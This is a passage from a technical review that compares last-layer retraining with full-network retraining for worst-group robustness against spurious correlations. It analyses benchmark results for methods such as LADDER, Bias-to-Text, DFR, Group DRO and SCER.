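| VinDr-Mammo | 45.6 (86.9) | 67.1 (82.7) | 68.1 (83.8) | 82.5 (86.2) |

LADDER had the highest WGA on all five datasets. It beat DFR by 3.2 points on Waterbirds, 1.8 on CelebA and 14.4 on VinDr-Mammo, its largest lead. The percentage gains in the paper look bigger because they are relative, so the increase from 68.1% to 82.5% on VinDr-Mammo appears as 21.1%. The paper also reports a 7.4% gain over DFR on the chest X-rays, but the figures in its table work out to 8.1%, or 5.7 points.

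LADDER's lead on Waterbirds depends on a weak baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for DFR, which is 4.7 points above the DFR result here and 1.5 above LADDER's. Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% with tuned Group DRO, the same as LADDER. LADDER therefore performs about as well on Waterbirds as good implementations that use true group labels, but there is little evidence that it performs better.

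Group DRO was weaker still when the classifier was a vision transformer. On Waterbirds, it reached a WGA of 53.1%, barely above ERM's 51.2%, while DFR reached 76.2% and LADDER 84.5%. The results were much closer on CelebA, with 80.1% for Group DRO, 81.1% for DFR and 83.4% for LADDER. Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, so its Waterbirds result may be due more to poor training settings than to a weakness of full-network retraining.

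The medical results need more caution. WGA there measures performance on one group of sick patients, those with a collapsed lung but no drain, or with a cancer or abnormality but no calcification. A classifier can improve on such a group by labeling more people sick, which also produces more false alarms. AUC wouldn't reveal this, because it measures how well the classifier ranks patients, not what threshold it uses to label them sick. LADDER's AUC was slightly below ERM's on all three datasets, so its gains in WGA did not come with better overall ranking.

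The groups can also be small. RSNA-Mammo has 486 patients with cancer, and 10% of the data is for testing. An even split would leave about 49 test patients with cancer, only some of them without calcifications, so LADDER's lead of 5.2 points over DFR could depend on a few patients. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for every medical result in its main comparison, which doesn't show how much the results would vary.

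Some of the proposed attributes may also be medically relevant. Calcification can be a real sign of breast cancer, and one attribute proposed for the chest X-rays was the size of the collapsed area. As with chest drains, the aim should be for the model to do well on patients who lack these signs. Ghosh and colleagues say that experts such as clinicians check the proposed attributes before retraining, so the medical version still involves some human judgement.

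Better captions helped LADDER on photographs. Changing the captioning model from BLIP to GPT-4o raised WGA from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA, although the appendix text gives higher GPT-4o figures of 94.5% and 91.9%. Captions affect which attributes the language model proposes rather than labeling the images directly, so a better caption may help by mentioning a detail that a simpler one leaves out. The choice of language model for proposing attributes mattered little for photographs, but for medical images GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

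It is unclear how much of LADDER's advantage over DFR comes from its labels. LADDER replaces the true labels with inferred ones, but it also replaces the single last layer with several and picks one for each image. In the closest test, which kept LADDER's retraining method and changed only the source of the groups, LADDER's own groups gave a higher WGA than those from Domino and FACTS, two systems that find groups by clustering images. This suggests that the quality of the groups matters, but separating the two effects would require a test with true labels and several last layers.

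### Full-network retraining with Bias-to-Text

B2T takes its keywords from captions of the validation images that the classifier gets wrong. A model called ClipCap generates the captions, and a keyword-extraction program picks up to 20 words or short phrases from them for each class.

Some of these keywords describe every image in the class, so B2T gives each one a CLIP score:

score(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

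Here a is the keyword, and sim is its average cosine similarity with the misclassified or correctly classified images. A keyword that fits both sets equally well scores about zero. For waterbirds, "forest" scored 2.12 on the paper's scale, while "species" scored −0.05. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.22. The classifier correctly classified only 38.2% of the blond images that matched "man", compared with 86.0% of all blond images.

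Kim and colleagues keep keywords that score above 1. On Waterbirds, the keywords for misclassified waterbirds describe land ("forest", "woods"), and those for misclassified landbirds describe water ("ocean", "beach"). These keywords supply phrases for both backgrounds, and CLIP labels each training image by its nearest phrase. On CelebA, some prompts contain "man" or "male" and the others contain no gender word.

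Finally, they train a ResNet-50 with Group DRO on the inferred groups. They try several combinations of learning rate, regularisation and correction for group size, and choose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The paper doesn't state whether the validation groups are true or inferred. If they are true, tuning still uses human group labels.

The results below are percentages, with average accuracy in brackets. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) are earlier methods that retrain the whole network using a first network's mistakes or predictions instead of group labels or language.

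| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 (97.3) | 47.7 (94.9) |
| JTT | 83.8 (89.3) | 81.5 (88.1) |
| CNC | 88.5 (90.9) | 88.8 (89.9) |
| Group DRO with B2T labels | 90.7 (92.1) | 90.4 (93.2) |
| Group DRO with true labels | 89.9 (91.5) | 90.0 (93.3) |

Group DRO with B2T labels beat CNC by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.6 on CelebA, so language seems to add something useful. It beat Group DRO with true labels by only 0.8 and 0.4 points, respectively, which is less than the standard deviation of the true-label results (1.3 and 1.5 points). Kim and colleagues took the baseline figures from the CNC paper rather than rerunning the methods.

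They suggest that errors in the true labels may explain the lead. This is possible, since the Waterbirds labels record which category a background photograph came from, and a forest photograph may also show a pond. But differences this small don't need a special explanation. B2T labels worked about as well as true labels on these two datasets.

A harder test used MetaShift, a collection of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. B2T found words such as "street" for misclassified cats and "room" for misclassified dogs. Kim and colleagues varied the weight of the minority groups in training, and also tried a version with ten classes. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

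| Classes | Minority weight | ERM | Group DRO, B2T labels | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 6% | 47.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 1% | 37.5 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 12% | 68.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 6% | 67.0 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 1% | 63.2 | 65.2 | 66.3 |

True labels did better than B2T labels in five of the six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.2 points, as one would expect if B2T gets some labels wrong. With two classes, B2T labels still gave about 90% or more of the improvement over ERM that true labels gave.

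B2T's keywords are much less useful without retraining. Kim and colleagues also added them to the prompts CLIP uses to classify the birds directly, which raised its WGA on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 61.7%, far below the 90.7% from Group DRO.

### How accurate are the inferred groups?

Kim and colleagues measured the quality of B2T's labels with receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot the share of minority images a method finds against its rate of false alarms. On Waterbirds and CelebA, B2T's curves were close to ideal and well above those of JTT, Domino and Failure Direction. They report these results only as plots and don't state what share of images got wrong labels.

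*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) reports a narrower measure, Precision@10. For each true minority group, it takes the best-matching inferred group and measures the share of that inferred group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the true group. B2T scored 92% on Waterbirds and 64% on CelebA, while Domino scored 90% and 87%. Domino's lead on CelebA is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The two measures can disagree because Precision@10 covers only the top ten images, while Group DRO uses the labels of every training image.

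ViG-Bias tries to improve the groups by hiding parts of each image before captioning it. It uses Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the regions that most influenced a classifier's prediction, then gives the captioning model only the regions above a chosen threshold. If a hair-colour classifier relies on the face, the caption is then more likely to mention gender. On CelebA, Marani and colleagues found that the heatmaps overlapped more with the face than with the hair when the classifier was relying on the spurious feature.

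With this change, B2T's Precision@10 rose from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. The researchers then trained whole networks with Group DRO on CelebA. WGA was 87.8% with the original B2T groups, 91.0% with the ViG-Bias groups and 88.4% with true labels. They also report an improvement over B2T on Waterbirds. The lead over true labels on CelebA may not be reliable, because the researchers give no standard deviations for the CelebA figures and tuned the heatmap threshold for each dataset. The method also can't isolate a spurious feature that has no particular location, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray.

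An irrelevant keyword seems to do little harm. When Kim and colleagues added "face" as a keyword alongside "man" on CelebA, WGA fell from 90.4% to 90.0%, well within the variation between runs. They argue that a meaningless keyword splits the data more or less at random, and that random groups don't change what Group DRO learns. This test added an extra grouping to a good one, so it doesn't measure the effect of putting images in the wrong group.

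Captions that miss the subject are a bigger problem. On chest X-rays, ClipCap produced nonsense such as a description of a broken nose, and Kim and colleagues concluded that B2T would need a specialised captioning model. LADDER avoided this by using real radiology reports and a version of CLIP for chest X-rays. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the reports with text generated by two chest X-ray models, LADDER did worse. LADDER's success on medical images is therefore partly due to better text, which might also help full-network retraining.

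### Why the results don't rank the two methods

It is tempting to compare LADDER's 91.4% on Waterbirds with the 90.7% from Group DRO with B2T labels. But the answer depends on the baseline:

| WGA (%) | LADDER, Waterbirds | LADDER, CelebA | B2T, Waterbirds | B2T, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM in the same paper | 69.1 | 62.2 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| True labels in the same paper (DFR for LADDER, Group DRO for B2T) | 88.2 | 87.1 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
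| Inferred labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 90.7 | 90.4 |

LADDER has the higher final worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds, and B2T has the higher WGA on CelebA. B2T improves more over ERM on both datasets, gaining 28.1 points on Waterbirds and 42.7 on CelebA, while LADDER gains 22.3 and 26.7. LADDER is ahead on both datasets when improvement is measured against using true group labels. None of these comparisons is fair, because the baselines come from different training runs with different settings.

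The same method can give different results in different papers. Group DRO with B2T labels reached 90.4% on CelebA in Kim and colleagues' experiments but 87.8% in Marani and colleagues'. That 2.6-point difference is larger than the gap between LADDER and B2T on either dataset.

LADDER fits its last layers on validation images, which the network has not been trained on and which, on Waterbirds, include more waterbirds on land than the training set does. B2T trains on the training set and uses the validation set to find keywords and choose settings. LADDER's result therefore reflects its better retraining data as well as its choice of layers.

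The labels available for tuning can matter even more. *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on Waterbirds without attribute labels for training or validation. ERM reached a WGA of 69.1%, the same as in the LADDER paper, but Group DRO reached only 73.1%, compared with 87.1% in the LADDER paper. Without attribute labels, Group DRO presumably has only the classes to use as groups, so it can't correct for the background. A baseline's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels it used.

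Luo and colleagues also use language in a way that fits neither kind of retraining. Their system captions the images, and a language model sorts the captions by attributes such as location. An image generator then makes extra training pictures for the rare groups. This raised WGA on Waterbirds to 79.1%. That is well below the results for LADDER and B2T, but this comparison is also unreliable because the methods use labels under different rules.

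LADDER has several last layers, so it can treat a bird over the ocean differently from a bird in a forest, which B2T can't do with its single network. A whole-network method could do the same by training one network per attribute, but that would take much more compute. To learn whether the feature extractor needs retraining, researchers would have to compare one last layer with one network, or several last layers with several networks.

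### A direct comparison

None of these four papers tests last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning with the same inferred groups. An experiment that did could start from the design Nguyen and colleagues used with true labels, in which both methods had the same set-aside data and Group DRO loss.

The new experiment would train one ERM network on part of the data and use CLIP to label the groups in the rest. Both methods would start from that network and retrain on the same images with the same inferred labels. The researchers would then repeat both runs with true labels:

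| Retrained weights | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | A | B |
| Whole network | C | D |

Comparing B with D would show which method works better with inferred groups. A − B and C − D would show how much accuracy each method loses when inferred labels replace true ones. For example, if last-layer retraining were more accurate with both kinds of label but lost more accuracy in the switch, it would be the better choice at the tested error rate but might fall behind full fine-tuning as label errors increased.

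Full fine-tuning may be at a disadvantage when the labelled set is small, as it was for Nguyen and colleagues. A further run should therefore give it inferred labels for all the training data, as B2T does with Group DRO. Labelling more images with CLIP needs no extra human annotation, so limiting both methods to a small set would remove one of the main benefits of language-inferred labels. Last-layer retraining would still need images that the network hadn't memorised.

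All tuning should use inferred validation groups, with true groups used only for the final test. Otherwise, true labels could help pick good settings for a method that is supposed to work without them. LADDER could also be run, once with a single last layer and once with several, to measure what the extra layers contribute.

The experiment would also need enough runs of each method. If WGA varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 points. With ten runs per method, the standard error falls to about 0.45. Three runs would be enough to detect a gap of about ten points, like the one Nguyen and colleagues found on Waterbirds, but not the gaps of less than a point between B2T labels and true labels on Waterbirds and CelebA. The experiment should also include datasets on which CLIP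 makes many mistakes, such as chest X-rays, because Waterbirds backgrounds are easy to label and would produce few errors with which to compare the two methods.

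## Do frozen features already encode the core feature?

On the standard benchmarks, frozen features mostly do encode the core feature. Even when an ERM classifier misclassifies most of a minority group, a new last layer trained on its frozen features can usually predict the core feature about as well as one trained on features from a Group DRO network. The clearest exception is a task in which a very simple spurious feature predicts every training label, because the network can then reach zero training error without learning anything harder. On Waterbirds, the features encode the core feature mostly because of ImageNet pretraining, so the benchmark is a poor test of what a network learns from biased data.

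### How to measure decodability

Decodability is how accurately a linear classifier can read a feature from the frozen features. Izmailov and colleagues measure it by applying DFR and computing the test WGA of the resulting network, which combines the frozen feature extractor e with the new last layer h′:

min_g P(h′(e(x)) = y | x is in group g)

DFR's balanced sample makes this a test of the core feature. If a Waterbirds network's features encoded only the background, the new layer couldn't distinguish waterbirds on land from landbirds on land. If it classified a share p of these images as waterbirds, its accuracy would be p on the first group and 1 − p on the second, so its WGA could not exceed 50%. A WGA well above 50% therefore means that the features also encode information about the bird.

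The same procedure works for the spurious feature if the new layer predicts the background instead of the bird. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without data augmentation, the background could be decoded with a WGA of 91.4%. This is close to the 91.1% for the bird in the ordinary ERM network, so the two features were about equally easy to decode.

The result is a lower bound on how well the frozen features encode the core feature, because DFR may not find the best linear layer and a more complex classifier might extract more information. The network may not have learned the core feature from the task, even if a classifier can decode it accurately. Useful features can come from earlier training, or they can be present because features that suit one kind of image often suit another.

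### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues first looked for the core feature without refitting anything. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of spurious correlation, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
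|---|---|---|
| Half of the birds on the matching background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was below chance, but with the backgrounds removed, it classified the birds almost as accurately as a network trained only on images without backgrounds.

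The scores inside the network explain how both results are possible. The score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird alone and its background alone. In an invented example where a positive score means waterbird, a gull contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3, so the total is −1 and the network predicts landbird. If plain grey replaces the forest, the score is +2 and the prediction is correct. The network had learned to recognise the gull but gave the forest more weight.

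The effect also appears when the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious one. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on this reversed task at 100% correlation, its WGA was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

Removing the background keeps the old last layer, so it doesn't quite test decodability. But refitting the last layer gives similar results for the networks, described earlier, that never saw the minority groups during ERM. It raised their WGA from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, WGA rose only from 66.0% to 73.0%, but leaving out the minority groups had not lowered the starting WGA there.

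### When the network fails to learn the core feature

Because ImageNet contains many birds, Waterbirds can't show whether a network would learn the core feature from biased data alone. The Dominoes datasets can. Each image has two halves, and Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, on them from random weights. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to tell apart and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the class, and comes in three versions:

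- MNIST-MNIST, with a handwritten 7 or 9
- MNIST-Fashion, with a picture of a coat or a dress
- MNIST-CIFAR, with a small photograph of a car or a truck

The digit in the top half matched the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of zero.

The researchers fitted a new linear layer to balanced data because blacking out the top half would have been an unfair test. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty half as a 1 and still ignore the bottom. At 95% and 99% correlation, the new layer recovered the core feature in all three datasets almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still did well on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, but not on MNIST-CIFAR, where the two halves differ most in difficulty.

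A control experiment makes the results at 100% correlation less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the images, which contain a 0 or a 1, and then fitted a new last layer to the full images. Accuracy was 61.4% on MNIST-CIFAR, 92.1% on MNIST-Fashion and 92.5% on MNIST-MNIST. Features for telling 0 from 1 are evidently good enough to separate coats from dresses. The networks trained on both halves at 100% correlation did about the same as this control on MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR, so there is no sign that they learned anything from the clothes or the vehicles. They clearly beat the control only on MNIST-MNIST, at 99% to 92%. Networks trained on both halves at lower correlations beat it on all three datasets.

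ColorMNIST shows a more gradual decline. It has five classes of handwritten digits and five colours, and each class has its own colour in most of the training images. A small convolutional network gave these WGAs, in per cent:

| Share of images in the class's colour | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

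Without any correlation, ERM reached 94.5%. A new last layer nearly matches this at correlations up to 95%, but falls 14 points short at 99.5%. The few exceptions in the training data may not be enough for the network to learn the core feature fully.

### How far this conflicts with extreme simplicity bias

The Dominoes experiments respond to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which argued that networks can rely only on the simplest feature and ignore every harder one. Its measure of a feature's simplicity is the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One of its datasets was the original MNIST-CIFAR, with 50,000 training images in which the digit and the vehicle both predict the class perfectly.

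Shah and colleagues tested which feature a network uses by randomly shuffling one feature across the test images so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left their output essentially unchanged.

Testing what the output depends on does not show what the features contain. Let w be the weights of the last layer, and suppose that swapping a car for a truck moves the features by a vector v. The output changes by w·v. If w is at right angles to v, the output stays the same however large v is, but a new last layer with different weights could still tell the car from the truck.

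Kirichenko and colleagues say in their introduction that their findings are contrary to those of Shah and colleagues, but later say, more accurately, that the two don't contradict each other. On MNIST-CIFAR at 100% correlation, the two papers' results agree even about the features, since a new last layer could hardly be used to identify the vehicle. The Dominoes results limit the claim to cases like this one, and most real datasets contain at least some examples that break the correlation.

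Shah and colleagues also built synthetic data in which the simple feature allows only 95% accuracy and the harder features allow 100%, and networks still relied on the simple one alone. In Dominoes at 95% correlation, by contrast, networks learned the harder feature well. The datasets are very different, and Shah and colleagues didn't measure decodability, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the evidence for extreme simplicity bias came from partly artificial datasets, used because features are easier to define in them.

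The amount of data may be part of the answer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the labels it gets wrong. A network should move from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the feature saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule. Suppose a digit predicts the class in 99% of images. Recording the exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per image, or 800 bits for 10,000 images and 8,000 bits for 100,000. If the rule for recognising vehicles takes an extra 2,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), it is worth learning only from the larger set. If the digit predicts the class in every image, there are no exceptions to record, so the vehicle rule is not worth learning from any amount of data. In the paper's experiments on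 a partly synthetic benchmark, networks followed the predicted sequence.

Even when a network learns both features, it may learn the spurious one first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked a ResNet-50's scores for landbirds on land during training on Waterbirds. The scores from the backgrounds alone settled much earlier than those from the birds alone. In a simplified model, they prove that the spurious feature dominates early training if

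β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of training examples in the majority groups. Roughly speaking, majority examples push the network towards the background and minority examples push it away, which leaves a net push of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird.

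Fazla and Hashemi also found that images with similar features, in both the trained ResNet-50 and CLIP, tended to share a background even when the birds looked quite different. A new last layer might still be able to tell the birds apart, because similarity mostly reflects the largest differences between images and a linear classifier can use a small one. Suppose the features were just two numbers, ±10 for the background and ±1 for the bird. A waterbird on water (10, 1) and a landbird on water (10, −1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet a linear classifier could separate them perfectly by the second number.

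### Features from ERM and from Group DRO

Even if the core feature is decodable after biased training, retraining the full network might make it easier to decode. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by training networks with ERM and with Group DRO, then fitting a new last layer to each with the same DFR procedure. They searched for good Group DRO settings but didn't tune ERM for WGA.

Another benchmark, FMOW, consists of satellite images that the classifier sorts into 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are five world regions. Africa and Oceania each supply only about 2% of the training images.

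Group DRO appears twice in the table, once with early stopping and once after a full training run. The figures are WGA in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, new last layer | Group DRO, stopped early | Stopped early, new last layer | Group DRO, full run | Full run, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 68.5 | 88.2 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 66.3 | 90.4 |
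| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 30.2 | 40.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 70.6 | 80.2 |

With the original last layers, early-stopped Group DRO beat ERM by 21.8 points on Waterbirds and 46.6 on CelebA. After DFR retrained the last layers of both networks, Group DRO trailed by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and led by only 1.7 on CelebA, which suggests that better features did not produce most of the original leads. Izmailov and colleagues also tried sampling equally from each group or class during training, but after DFR no robust method beat ERM by more than two points on any dataset.

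Retraining the last layer also did little for the best Group DRO runs. On Waterbirds, it raised ERM by 22.2 points but lowered early-stopped Group DRO by 0.8, which suggests that Group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer for its features. FMOW is an exception, with a gain of 9.4 points, but its training images predate 2016 and its validation and test images do not, so a layer fitted to validation images can adapt to the later period.

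Group DRO updates every weight in the network, but the evidence is that these updates do not make the core feature much easier to decode, so nearly all of the method's benefit comes from how the last layer weights the features.

This also helps explain why Group DRO needs so much regularisation. On Waterbirds, a full run without early stopping lost 22.2 points of WGA, but training a new last layer recovered most of them. Long training had mainly damaged the last layer and had only slightly damaged the features. Weight decay, the usual form of the ℓ2 penalty, had a similar effect in ERM networks. On CelebA, of all the weight decay strengths tested, zero gave the lowest WGA before DFR and the highest after it.

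Differences of one or two points between feature extractors are hard to interpret because DFR can miss a better last layer. On CivilComments, it replaced a last layer that scored 80.4% with one that scored 77.3%, so the same features allowed a score at least three points higher than DFR reached. The researchers also give no standard deviations for Group DRO on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Neither problem could hide a gap as large as the original ones on Waterbirds and CelebA.

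The choice of network affected the features more than the choice between ERM and Group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and found that those with higher average accuracy also had higher WGA after DFR. ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network with more extensive pretraining, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds without any robust training of the feature extractor. On MultiNLI, also without robust training, replacing the language model BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large raised WGA after DFR from 73.8% to 84.8%.

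### Features from pretraining and from the task

A fine-tuned network may have learned its core features from the biased task or brought them from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these sources by leaving out one stage at a time and fitting a new last layer to balanced validation data. The WGAs for a ResNet-50, in per cent, were:

| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
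|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Task only, from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |

High WGA on Waterbirds depends almost entirely on ImageNet pretraining. Features from an ImageNet-pretrained network, with no fine-tuning on Waterbirds, gave a WGA of 88.7%, or 88.2% in a similar test by Izmailov and colleagues. Fine-tuning added only four or five points. Without pretraining, WGA was barely above chance, probably because 4,795 images are too few to train a ResNet-50 from random weights.

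With more extensive pretraining, fine-tuning on Waterbirds makes almost no difference. ConvNext Large reached 94.0% without it and 94.3% with it. Its pretraining data, a larger version of ImageNet, includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main measure of feature learning. The same concern applies to results with language-inferred groups, because LADDER and B2T both rely heavily on Waterbirds, where the feature extractor was nearly good enough before either method was applied.

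CelebA is a better test. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, while training from random weights on CelebA's 162,770 images gave 85.0%, so the network learned a lot about hair colour from biased data. ConvNext XLarge, a large pretrained network, still reached 88.3% before any training on CelebA, compared with 92.2% for the best fine-tuned model.

In many of the CelebA models, gender also became harder to decode during ordinary training, even though it was the spurious feature. The background in Waterbirds and the region in FMOW showed no consistent change.

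Satellite images and chest X-rays look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. On both, training on the task improved decodability for every model that Izmailov and colleagues tried. Pretraining still helped with satellite images, where a randomly initialised ResNet-50 wasn't competitive. Even after pretraining, fine-tuning and DFR, the ResNet-50 correctly classified only 41.6% of the satellite images from FMOW's worst region. Using features learned with Group DRO raised this by less than a percentage point, while ConvNext Small reached 50.6%, which again suggests that a better network helps more than robust training.

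The X-ray results are less certain because the data include no healthy patients with a chest drain, so DFR can't build a sample in which the drain is unrelated to the disease. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the last layer to all the validation data without balancing it. They measured AUC separately for sick patients with and without a drain, and the lower of the two rose from 68.8% to 71.6%. The new layer could still use the drain, so this gain is weaker evidence that the features encode the disease itself. They couldn't train with group DRO because the training images lack drain labels. Training the network by sampling equally from sick and healthy patients gave 72.5% after refitting.

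For text, how well the core feature can be decoded depends on both pretraining and fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, where chance is 33%, a new last layer on BERT-Base reached 37.4% before the network was fine-tuned on the task and 73.8% after. Training on the task from random weights reached only 45.4%. Fine-tuning also made the negation words, which are the spurious feature, easier to decode (from 69.9% to 83.6%), so the network learned more about both features.

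Pretraining can also leave a feature too weak for a new last layer to use fully. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on images whose shape suggests one class and texture another. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of them by shape. Training a new last layer on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. But training the whole network also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet to 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for the new last layer. When both were trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, the gap in shape-based classification was only 4.1 points, with 30.6% for the last layer and 34.7% for the whole network.

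### Do newer full-network methods produce better features?

Group DRO changes the features only indirectly, through its weighted loss, but some newer methods act on them directly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* proposes one, SCER, which adds two terms to the Group DRO loss.

SCER averages the features of each group and uses the averages to find two directions. The spurious direction Δ_s is the average difference between backgrounds within a class, such as waterbirds on water against waterbirds on land. The core direction Δ_c is the average difference between classes on the same background. If β is the last layer's weight vector for a class and σ is the standard deviation of the score it produces, then

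S = β·Δ_s / σ and C = β·Δ_c / σ

measure how much the classifier responds to each direction. SCER averages both quantities over the classes and minimises

Group DRO loss + λ_s S − λ_c C

where λ_s and λ_c set the strength of the two terms. The justification comes from a simplified model with two classes and two backgrounds, in which every group's features form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape and the minority groups are almost absent from training. The worst-group error is then usually Φ(S/2 − C/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With S = 1 and C = 3, for instance, the error is 15.9%. Reducing S to zero would cut it to 6.7%.

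To reduce S, either the feature extractor must bring the two backgrounds closer together or the last layer must turn β away from the spurious direction. A new last layer can do the second on frozen features, provided that turning β away doesn't also weaken the layer's response to the core feature. A low S therefore doesn't show that the features have improved.

SCER's final accuracy is good. The researchers compared it with early-stopped Group DRO in the experimental setup of Izmailov and colleagues, which also allows a comparison with ERM features after DFR. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

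| Dataset | ERM features, new last layer | Group DRO, stopped early | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| CelebA | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| MultiNLI | 72.6 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| CivilComments, four groups | 78.8 | 80.4 | 82.9 |

A better last layer might explain much of SCER's lead over DFR. On MultiNLI, where that lead is largest, Nguyen and colleagues also reached 77.9% by fitting the last layer with Group DRO on frozen ERM features. On CelebA they reached 90.6%, within 1.3 points of SCER. On CivilComments, DFR made an already good last layer 3.1 points worse, so SCER's 4.1-point lead over DFR is weak evidence about the features.

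The paper supports its claim of better features with two-dimensional feature maps and heatmaps. In the maps, Waterbirds images cluster by background under ERM and by bird type under SCER. This suggests that SCER makes the background less prominent, but such maps mostly reflect large differences between images, and bird type can be decodable from the features without dominating the map. The heatmaps show SCER focusing more on the bird than ERM or Group DRO does, but they trace the final prediction, so they reflect the last layer as well as the features.

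No one has yet frozen SCER's features, fit a new last layer to the same balanced data used for ERM and Group DRO, and compared the results. The evidence so far supports the claim that SCER improves final accuracy, but not that it makes core features more decodable.

Other recent results leave the same question open because they are also final accuracies. The SCER paper lists ElRep, a 2025 method that penalises the size of the features, at 88.8% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, against 91.0% and 90.4% for DFR. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that a high WGA doesn't by itself show that the feature extractor has become invariant to the spurious attribute. Invariance is also a stricter goal than decodability, since a classifier can ignore a background that its features still encode.

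The strongest evidence that SCER learns better features comes from a version of ColorMNIST with two classes and two colours, in which one of the four groups has no training examples. SCER reached a WGA of 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO and 9.7% for ERM. Reweighting the training data can't help a group with no examples in it. However, the comparison leaves out DFR, which could have used examples of the missing group from the balanced validation set. The paper argues that DFR fails completely when minority groups are absent from training, but Kirichenko and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since networks they trained without those groups recovered well once the last layer was retrained with minority examples.

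## Can a new last layer separate the core feature from the spurious one?

A new last layer can usually separate the two features well enough to raise worst-group accuracy (WGA), but often not completely. A frozen network can encode the core feature but mix it with the spurious one so that no linear weights can fully separate them. Retraining slightly more than the last layer or rescaling the features first sometimes helps.

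### How the two signals get mixed

Suppose a network describes each Waterbirds image with only two features. Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The first feature equals c + 3s, and the second equals s.

| Group | First feature | Second feature | First − 3 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 4 | 1 | 1 |
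| Landbirds on water | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Waterbirds on land | −2 | −1 | 1 |
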